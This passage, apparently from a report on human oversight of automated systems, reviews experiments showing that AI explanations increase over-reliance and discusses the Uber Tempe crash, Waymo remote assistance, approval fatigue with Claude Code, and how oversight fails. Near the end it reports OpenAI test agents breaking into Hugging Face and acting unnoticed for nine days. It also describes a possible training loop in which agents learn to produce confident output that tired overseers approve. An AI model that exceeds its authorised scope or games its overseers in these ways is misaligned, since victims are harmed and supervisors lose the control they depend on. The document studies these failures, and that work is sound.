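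| Type of help | Kept a right answer when the advice was wrong | Changed a wrong answer when the advice was right | Overall accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted chat about the participant's reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chat | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 minutes |

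The first column is the most relevant to supervision, because it shows how often people stuck to a correct judgement against bad advice. All four forms of explanation made people significantly less likely to do so, and the GPT-4 chat was also significantly worse than the dashboard. Each participant faced at most about three such cases, so individual scores were coarse, but the drop from 57% to 11% is large.

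Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Explanations made people follow more of both the good and the bad advice, and the effects roughly cancelled out. Every group did worse on average than the AI system alone, so a participant who accepted all the advice would have scored higher than most. But that participant would have been useless as a supervisor, because a supervisor helps only when the system is wrong.

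He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Participants who reported more understanding and trust, or rated the explanations more useful, tended to over-rely more. An operator's enthusiasm for a chatbot may therefore be a warning sign of over-reliance, although a correlation can't show that enthusiasm causes it.

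The GPT-4 group also did significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations on what the researchers call objective feature understanding. To measure this, the researchers asked participants which three facts had influenced their own decision, then compared these with the facts that had most influenced the AI system. This result is harder to interpret, because a person could understand the system perfectly and still base their decision on different facts.

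Another reason for caution about the GPT-4 result is that the researchers added that group as a follow-up, which was not part of their preregistration (the public plan filed before collecting data). GPT-4 is also old by now. A newer model might explain the tools' output more accurately, but it would probably also be more fluent, and fluency may be part of the problem.

Claims that chat is better than a dashboard need similar caution. The paper's abstract reports better understanding and higher trust with chat, but the differences in the main tests were not significant.

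### Explanations and sources

The explanations in the loan study described how an AI system worked. People also ask language models for answers directly, and the explanation is then an argument for the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on this kind of use with 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional assistant whose responses the researchers had prepared with commercial language models. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses included an explanation, some included links to sources, some included both and some included neither.

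| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones when they had no other information, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

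Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The 4.6-point rise for wrong answers would not be convincing alone, since its margin of error is about six points by a rough calculation, but it is consistent with the loan study. Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found a model's explanations persuasive even when its output was wrong.

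Sources helped more, raising agreement with right answers by about six points and reducing agreement with wrong ones by ten. These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources a language model gives.

Satisfaction followed a different pattern. When Kim and colleagues asked readers whether a response justified its answer well, adding an explanation raised the average rating for wrong answers from 2.81 to 5.51 out of 7, almost the same as the 5.52 for right answers with an explanation. Readers' ratings therefore did not distinguish explanations of wrong answers from explanations of right ones. This is stronger evidence against relying on ratings than the earlier log study, which left out the model's mistakes.

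Explanations also led people to ask fewer follow-up questions. Participants wrote one for 65% of wrong answers when they had neither an explanation nor sources, but for only 28% when they had an explanation. An operator who stops asking questions loses one of her main ways of discovering that the system has missed something.

### Confidence in the right cases

For trust to be calibrated, people need the right average level of confidence and must also be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) distinguishes two ways people's confidence in a model's answers can go wrong. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's internal confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

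The distinction matters for supervision because it is easy for an operator to be well calibrated on average when the system is reliable. If 95% of drone adaptations are good, an operator who is 95% sure of every adaptation is well calibrated on average, but her confidence doesn't help her find the bad ones. For that she needs better discrimination, which means being less sure of the bad adaptations than of the good ones.

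In the experiments, longer explanations increased people's confidence even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Adding detail to help an operator may therefore only make the operator more confident. This is another problem for COMPASS. If readers also accept longer explanations more readily, its rule will favour those explanations whether or not they help.

### Stating uncertainty

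The most obvious remedy for unwarranted confidence is to have the model state how uncertain it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, both gaps narrowed when researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. The narrower discrimination gap is the more useful result for supervision because it means that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which a warning attached to every answer couldn't help them do.

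In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how an AI's expressions of uncertainty affected 404 people answering medical questions. First-person phrases, such as the one in the title, reduced but did not eliminate over-reliance on wrong answers. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

For a drone operator, the most important uncertainty is usually in the planner's forecast, which the language model's confidence doesn't measure. Suppose the planner predicts that drone 4 will land with 21% of its battery, and its forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. The chance of landing below the 20% limit is then about 40%. An explanation that gives only the 21% forecast is accurate but omits this chance, which would help the operator most in deciding.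 The planner can calculate it from its record of past forecasts, although the result would still not account for the farmer's light.

### Making contradictions and sources visible

In the experiment with Theta, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

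This suggests that software could help by highlighting contradictions, as Kim and colleagues propose. They didn't test this, and the contradictions happened to occur in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. Participants still agreed with most of the answers that contradicted themselves, even though the explanations were short and needed no special knowledge.

Highlighting contradictions could have exposed at most three of the twelve wrong explanations in this experiment, since the other nine were consistent. Better models may produce fewer contradictions but still make mistakes, which would make highlighting less useful. In a drone team, comparing explanations with the planner's record could catch more mistakes, because it can also find explanations that are consistent but false.

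Links to sources are similarly limited because most people don't follow them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links probably don't account for all of this difference.

Checking sources also takes time. Participants averaged about 127 seconds on a question when they clicked on a source and 65 seconds when they had sources but didn't click. Neither fits within a 20-second veto window, so an operator would need to see the planner's key figures without clicking.

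### Asking people to think first

Another remedy is to make people form their own view before they see the system's. The loan experiment included this step for everyone, and it didn't prevent over-reliance. When members of the GPT-4 group first answered correctly and then received wrong advice, they kept their answer only 11% of the time.

He and colleagues also tested a stronger version, the chat about the participant's own reasons. It reminded participants which facts they had considered most important and compared these with the AI system's reasons. The researchers expected this to improve both trust and appropriate reliance, but found no significant difference from the ordinary scripted chat. (Herrewijnen's group recommends a related approach, in which a language model gives arguments for and against and leaves the decision to the person. The null result doesn't rule that out, but it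 does suggest that the idea needs testing before anyone depends on it.)

He and colleagues cite a more encouraging experiment from 2021 by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos. It tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI system's advice, such as making them wait for it. These reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The system was not generative, but the ratings are another reason to doubt that satisfaction is a good guide. If a company let its operators choose a design, they might well pick the one that does least to prevent over-reliance.

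An operator on the loop would find it difficult to predict a good route before seeing each of the program's proposals. Many predictions would take her more than 20 seconds, and with six drones she would have no time for anything else. She could instead do this for a small random sample of proposals, which would keep her in practice and give her employer a record of how often her judgement differs from the program's.

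### Letting people correct the system

Correcting a system might teach people where it fails. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on how correcting a system affects people's impressions of it, none of which used generative AI. In the first, a simulated program drew boxes around objects in images. Some participants could adjust the boxes, while others only marked whether the program was right.

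People who adjusted the boxes trusted the program less and thought it less accurate. Whether they believed it was learning from their corrections made no significant difference. Participants in every group thought the program got worse over time, although its accuracy never changed.

The other two experiments used a program that identified the topic of a text, and participants could adjust its list of the most relevant words. Which words belong on the list is partly a matter of opinion. In these experiments, correcting the list had no measurable effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Unlike in the earlier experiments, people thought the program was improving, although its accuracy was again constant.

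In the image experiment, lower trust made people's impressions of the system less accurate, so it isn't necessarily a cure for over-reliance. An operator who spends her shift correcting small errors may come to underestimate the system and veto good adaptations. Honeycutt and colleagues also mention earlier findings that people are more willing to use an imperfect system if they can correct it, so designers can't assume that making corrections always makes people more sceptical.

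Operators still need a way to correct the system, for instance when it has a wrong wind reading. To keep operators' trust calibrated, the display could show how often the system has been right and which errors they have fixed.

### From a quiz to a shift

An operator differs from these participants in ways that could reduce or worsen over-reliance. She has more experience, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that an expert may spot flawed reasoning that convinces a lay reader. However, people in the loan and quiz experiments, unlike an operator on the loop, had to answer every question and could take as long as they liked.

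As in the earlier laboratory experiments, wrong advice was far more common than it would be in a reliable system. The results for Theta show why this matters if rejecting good adaptations is also counted as a harm. Among answers with sources, leaving out the explanation increased rejections of wrong answers by 8.7 points and rejections of right ones by 6.5.

If the same differences applied to 1,000 adaptations, ten of them bad, operators without explanations would catch about one more bad adaptation and reject about 64 more good ones. If half of the adaptations were bad, they would catch about 44 more bad ones and reject about 33 more good ones. These figures are only illustrative, because operators would probably reject good adaptations far less often than people rejected right answers in a difficult quiz. But they show why a company shouldn't remove explanations just because they increased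 over-reliance in a laboratory.

It would make more sense to change what the explanation contains. Participants in the loan and quiz experiments had no information that the AI system lacked, whereas drone 4's operator has just spoken to the farmer. A list of the facts that the program used would help her more than a persuasive case for the valley, because she could notice that the light on the ridge isn't among them.

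Researchers could test this with experienced drone operators and a simulated search. Shortly before a drone turns away, each operator would get a phone call about a light in the area it is about to leave. Some would then see a fluent paragraph that justifies the turn, some a short list of the facts behind it, and some no explanation. The researchers would count how many operators in each group vetoed the turn in time. They would also need similar turns without a phone call, to count how many good adaptations operators in each group vetoed.

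## Records and accident reports from systems in use

Participants' mistakes in those experiments harmed nobody. Accident investigators and companies have recorded how people supervised real systems. The four cases below are ordered by the number of systems supervised, from one test car to more than a thousand software agents. As the number rises, the supervisors see less of what each system does.

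### One car, one operator

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. She was on the loop because the car would keep driving if she did nothing, but she could brake or steer at any time.

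The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the trip. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes, and the car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The later times in the table come from an NTSB summary.

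| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The sensors detect Herzberg |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up from the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 0.02 seconds | She starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

At 39 mph a car covers about 17 metres a second. One second was too little, since drivers in the takeover experiments needed 2.72 seconds on average to take over. If the operator had been watching and had reacted in that average time after the sensors detected Herzberg, the car would have travelled about 47 metres before she braked and perhaps 22 more before it stopped. It had nearly 100 metres in which to stop. She might not have seen Herzberg as early as the sensors did, because it was almost ten at night, but she would have had some chance of stopping in time.

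The NTSB found that the crash probably happened because the operator, distracted by her phone throughout the trip, failed to monitor the road and the driving system. Investigators also faulted Uber for inadequately assessing safety risks and, as Transport Topics reported, for ineffective oversight of its operators. METRO Magazine adds that they criticised an "inadequate safety culture", and that the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off while Uber's system drove. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's system failed to recognise Herzberg as a jaywalking pedestrian, and its designers had not built it to brake to avoid an imminent collision.

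That left a distracted person as the only protection. For designers of supervision, the findings about the company are more useful than the finding about the phone, because no company can hire only people who never get distracted, but it can check whether they are watching the road and leave the factory-installed automatic braking switched on.

The case is weak evidence about how often supervision fails, because investigators open a file only after a crash. If Uber's operators had met 200 dangerous situations and dealt with 199 of them, the file would contain one failure, the same as if they had met one dangerous situation and missed it. The file also doesn't show how many other operators looked at their phones on trips that ended safely.

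### Remote staff who answer questions

Driverless taxis have nobody in the driver's seat, but their companies employ people who can help from a distance. Waymo's letter of 17 February 2026 to the US senator Edward Markey describes how this works when one of its cars meets something ambiguous:

1. The car sends a request, and software assigns it to a free agent with the right certification.
2. The agent answers a question or suggests a path, for instance around an obstacle.
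3. The car's software decides whether to follow the advice. In one of Waymo's examples, it delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.
4. The agent goes back to a general pool and takes the next request, from whichever car sends it.

Waymo's agents answer a car's question in "a matter of seconds" on average, and Waymo claims that the car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives. The agents cannot steer the cars, and the closest they come is prompting a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

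Other companies set different limits on what remote staff can do. Tesla's can, as a last resort, drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, allows its remote staff only to give advice. If nobody answers, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

Waymo's agents are not quite on the loop, because they do not watch any car continuously and can intervene only after a car's software requests help. A supervisor is most valuable when the system fails to detect its own error, and these agents may never see such cases. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, partly because three of them had driven into an active construction closure. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone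 incidents* also describes a trip in May on which a passenger, Elliot Slade, noticed construction signs, lights and police while his car sped up. Slade saw the problem but was not responsible for supervising the car. If the software detected nothing unusual in either case, nothing would have triggered a request to an agent.

Remote agents can also give wrong advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The car's software acted on that information, although it is supposed to reject unsafe suggestions.

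Markey's office also worries about transmission delays, which for Waymo are about 150 milliseconds one way from US centres and 250 from the Philippines. Such delays matter a great deal for remote driving. For advice that takes several seconds to prepare, an extra tenth of a second each way is minor compared with the time a car might wait for a free agent.

### How many cars per agent

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) appears to have the latest company figures that give both the number of agents and the number of vehicles. As of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. Some of those agents handle crashes and emergencies, and some of the vehicles are parked, so the ratio on the road could be higher or lower.

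The fleet has since grown. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, and *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports more than half a million rides a week, up from 400,000 in February. If Waymo still had 70 agents, there would be one for every 56 cars, but it may well have hired more.

Staffing ratios are hard to interpret without the number of requests for help, and all seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo's February figures work out to 34 trips an hour for each agent on duty. If every trip produced one request, an agent would get one about every 106 seconds, which seems manageable if the requests are spread out.

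### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the requests were no longer spread out. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission:

- From about noon, traffic lights began to fail, and the cars coped without notable problems.
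- At about 3 p.m., Waymo started to recall some cars because its own depots had lost power.
- At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume, and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions, waiting.
- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service.

The cars that waited were under human-in-the-loop control, whatever the usual arrangement. Waymo stresses in its letter that its software stays in control and resolves most of its queries without human help. According to the filing, however, cars that sent a query about a junction waited in traffic until an agent had dealt with it.

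An invented example shows how quickly such a queue can grow. Suppose 500 cars are in the dark area and an agent needs 15 seconds per request. On an ordinary day, each car asks once every 20 minutes, which keeps about six agents busy. In the power cut, each car asks after every two minutes of driving. If the requests are evenly spaced, the time from request to answer depends on the number of agents like this:

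| Agents available | Time to an answer |
|---|---|
| 56 | 15 seconds |
| 40 | 1 minute 8 seconds |
| 20 | 4 minutes 15 seconds |
| 12 | 8 minutes 25 seconds |

At one agent for every 43 cars, 500 cars would have about 12 agents. That is twice as many as they need on the ordinary day and about a fifth of what they need in the power cut. Waymo can move agents from other cities' requests, which helps unless those cities also need more agents than usual.

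Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without help. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, staff or first responders had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings probably went smoothly.

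San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) gives a harsher account. It reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars. Its count of 63 manual retrievals matches the filing. At a state hearing in January, a Waymo representative had described a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

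The individual agents had little chance of preventing this because each saw one question from one car at a time, and the problem was the pattern across many cars. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Only someone in charge of the whole fleet could intervene effectively, by suspending the service, and this happened nearly an hour after the surge in requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

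Waymo has since added an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also now mark a whole region as blacked out so that its cars request confirmation less often. This is sensible, since Waymo introduced the confirmations in its early days, when its fleet was smaller, but it also removes some human checks at dark junctions. It is hard to say how much safety those checks provided, because Waymo admits that, without an expert review of each stop, it cannot always tell whether the car needed help.

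Waymo reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. This figure compares robotaxis with human drivers, so it does not measure how much remote staff contribute to safety. To measure that, Waymo would have to compare its cars with similar cars that had more remote staff or none.

### Approving what a coding agent does

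Software developers now supervise machines too. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked for permission before each such action, so the developer could see the proposed command, take as long as she liked, and refuse. Many users gave up this human-in-the-loop control even though the conditions for it were unusually good.

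All the figures on how users' habits change with experience come from Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which The Greek Courier reposted. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when people use it more. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises the study, about 20% of use among people with fewer than 50 sessions was on full auto-approve, where the agent no longer asks. Among those with 750 or more sessions, it was over 40%. Yet the interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% at around ten sessions to about 9%.

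One reading, shared by Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, is that people learn to supervise by exception. They stop checking every step and save their effort for when something looks wrong. This may be right, but none of the figures counts how many bad actions users caught, and the figures would look much the same if supervision hadn't improved. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once she switches to auto-approve, she has to interrupt instead, so interruptions would rise even if she objected as often as before. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, and people who found the agent frustrating probably never reached 750 sessions.

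The time available varies widely. A typical stretch of work by the agent lasted 45 seconds, according to the wiki, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. In the experiments Bainbridge cited, people could not watch a quiet display effectively for that long.

A later report by Anthropic, covering about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. This is the company's closest figure for the time people spend managing agents, but it measures all use of the tool and may not separate time spent reviewing changes from time when the agent works unattended.

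### Approval fatigue

When people approve too many requests, they stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and names it as a drawback of Claude Code's permission prompts. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading requests, since most are probably harmless. If one request in 100 would do damage, the 3% that users refuse could include all of the harmful ones or none. To find out, somebody has to identify which requests were harmful.

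Anthropic has made auto mode, which spares users most of this clicking, the default on several of its plans. If supervision is classified by what happens when the person does nothing, this change moves many users from in the loop to on the loop without their having to decide anything. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who use it produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). The comparison with manual review would be important if outsiders confirmed it. The pull request figure measures output, and teams that adopt auto mode early may already have been more productive.

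Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are much more pessimistic in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A developer has to pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, so she relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that it will do what its plan describes. Her own skills also fade, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

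Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop to Bainbridge's argument, though they do not measure it. Companies can use approvals to train and evaluate their agents. If tired users approve whatever looks confident and is easy to skim, training may favour agents that produce such output, which would make the next user's job harder.

This position paper takes much of its evidence from other activities, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and also draws on developers' accounts of their own boredom. The individual parts of its argument are plausible, and laboratory work on complacency supports several of them. Studies that follow the same people for months are still needed to test the claim that agents wear down their overseers over that time. The rising interruption rate in Anthropic's data is weak evidence against the claim, for the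 reasons above.

### Fewer approvals, chosen better

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. The examples below apply these remedies to a developer who supervises a coding agent. Most of the drawbacks in the last column are easy to foresee.

| Remedy | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | She writes down her own solution before she sees the agent's | Slow if she does it every time |
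| Decision design | Software checks routine actions, and she reviews the rest in batches | The software may misjudge what is routine |
| Behavioural monitoring | Her employer plants errors, or checks whether her reviews get shorter | It is workplace surveillance, and people may play to the measure |
| Training and exercises | She regularly does some of the work without the agent | Lost output |
| Workload and scheduling | She takes enforced breaks and swaps tasks with colleagues | More staff |
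| Role design | Somebody who gains nothing from an approval does the reviewing | Users of coding agents usually review their own |

Robotaxi companies already do some of this. Waymo's remote agents can log out when they are tired, and software reassigns their requests. But Waymo also judges agents partly on how quickly they handle requests. This resembles the targets that Mitchell and colleagues want to remove because they discourage scrutiny. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

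Decision design seems the most promising of the six for approval fatigue, because it reserves the overseer's limited attention for decisions where her judgement matters. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, two of them harmful, and a developer who gives each one five seconds catches 30% of the harmful ones. If software approves 90 routine requests, she can give the other ten 50 seconds each in the same total time. If she then catches 70% of the harmful requests that reach her, she catches more overall as long as the software passes at least 43% of the harmful requests on to her (0.30 / 0.70). If it passes on 90%, she catches 63% overall, and nearly one in five of the requests she sees is harmful, which gives her a reason to keep reading them.

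That standard is easy to meet for dangers that somebody has foreseen, such as deleting a database, but much harder for dangers that only the developer knows about, like the farmer's light in the drone example. The designer also has to revise the list as circumstances change. Waymo's requests for confirmation at dark junctions were a reasonable use of an agent's time when there were few cars, but not when hundreds of cars sent them on the same evening.

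Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the person has to keep track of a plan already under way. Another is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree in part, but warn that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust, which fits the loan experiment. Nor can any display make up for a shift that is too long. They also think nobody has shown that agents will become reliable enough to need no overseer, and the events of summer 2026 illustrate this well.

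### More than a thousand agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' skill at cyberattacks when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (and employs Mitchell and Ghosh). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack. The dates, including those in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), give this timeline for the supervision:

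| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them |

OpenAI therefore traced the attack nine days after it began and four days after the victim made it public. The company evidently could intervene, since it did so once it knew. Until then, nobody at OpenAI knew that its own agents were carrying out an attack, so the agents were in effect fully autonomous for those nine days. An approval button or a veto window would not have helped, because nobody knew what to veto.

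Agents on this scale are hard to follow partly because they produce so much material. METR found that they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. One person spending ten seconds on each would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to look through them. Somebody would have to sort them by machine first, and a language model is an obvious candidate. As with the filter in the approval example, the overseer would then see only what the model passed on.

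This was one incident in one kind of test, and it became known because it went badly and a victim reported it. Evaluations in which a supervisor stopped a stray agent after ten minutes would not have produced comparable reports, so the nine days don't show how long OpenAI usually takes.

### Where a generative aid would fit

None of these records isolates the effect of giving the operator a generative aid. The Tempe crash happened before such aids were available. In the two cases with software agents, the generative model was the system that needed supervision. Any gain in the developers' output therefore comes from the agent's work and is not evidence that a generated explanation helps them catch its mistakes.

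Robotaxi control rooms look like a better place to find out whether generative AI helps supervisors, because they handle a steady flow of short, similar decisions and Waymo logs every exchange. But a before-and-after comparison would mislead even there. After the power cut, Waymo changed its alerts, the outage information its cars use, the training of its hotline staff and the way it ranks urgent problems. If it had also given its agents a language model to summarise each scene, and the next power cut had gone smoothly, nobody could have told which of the five changes was responsible.
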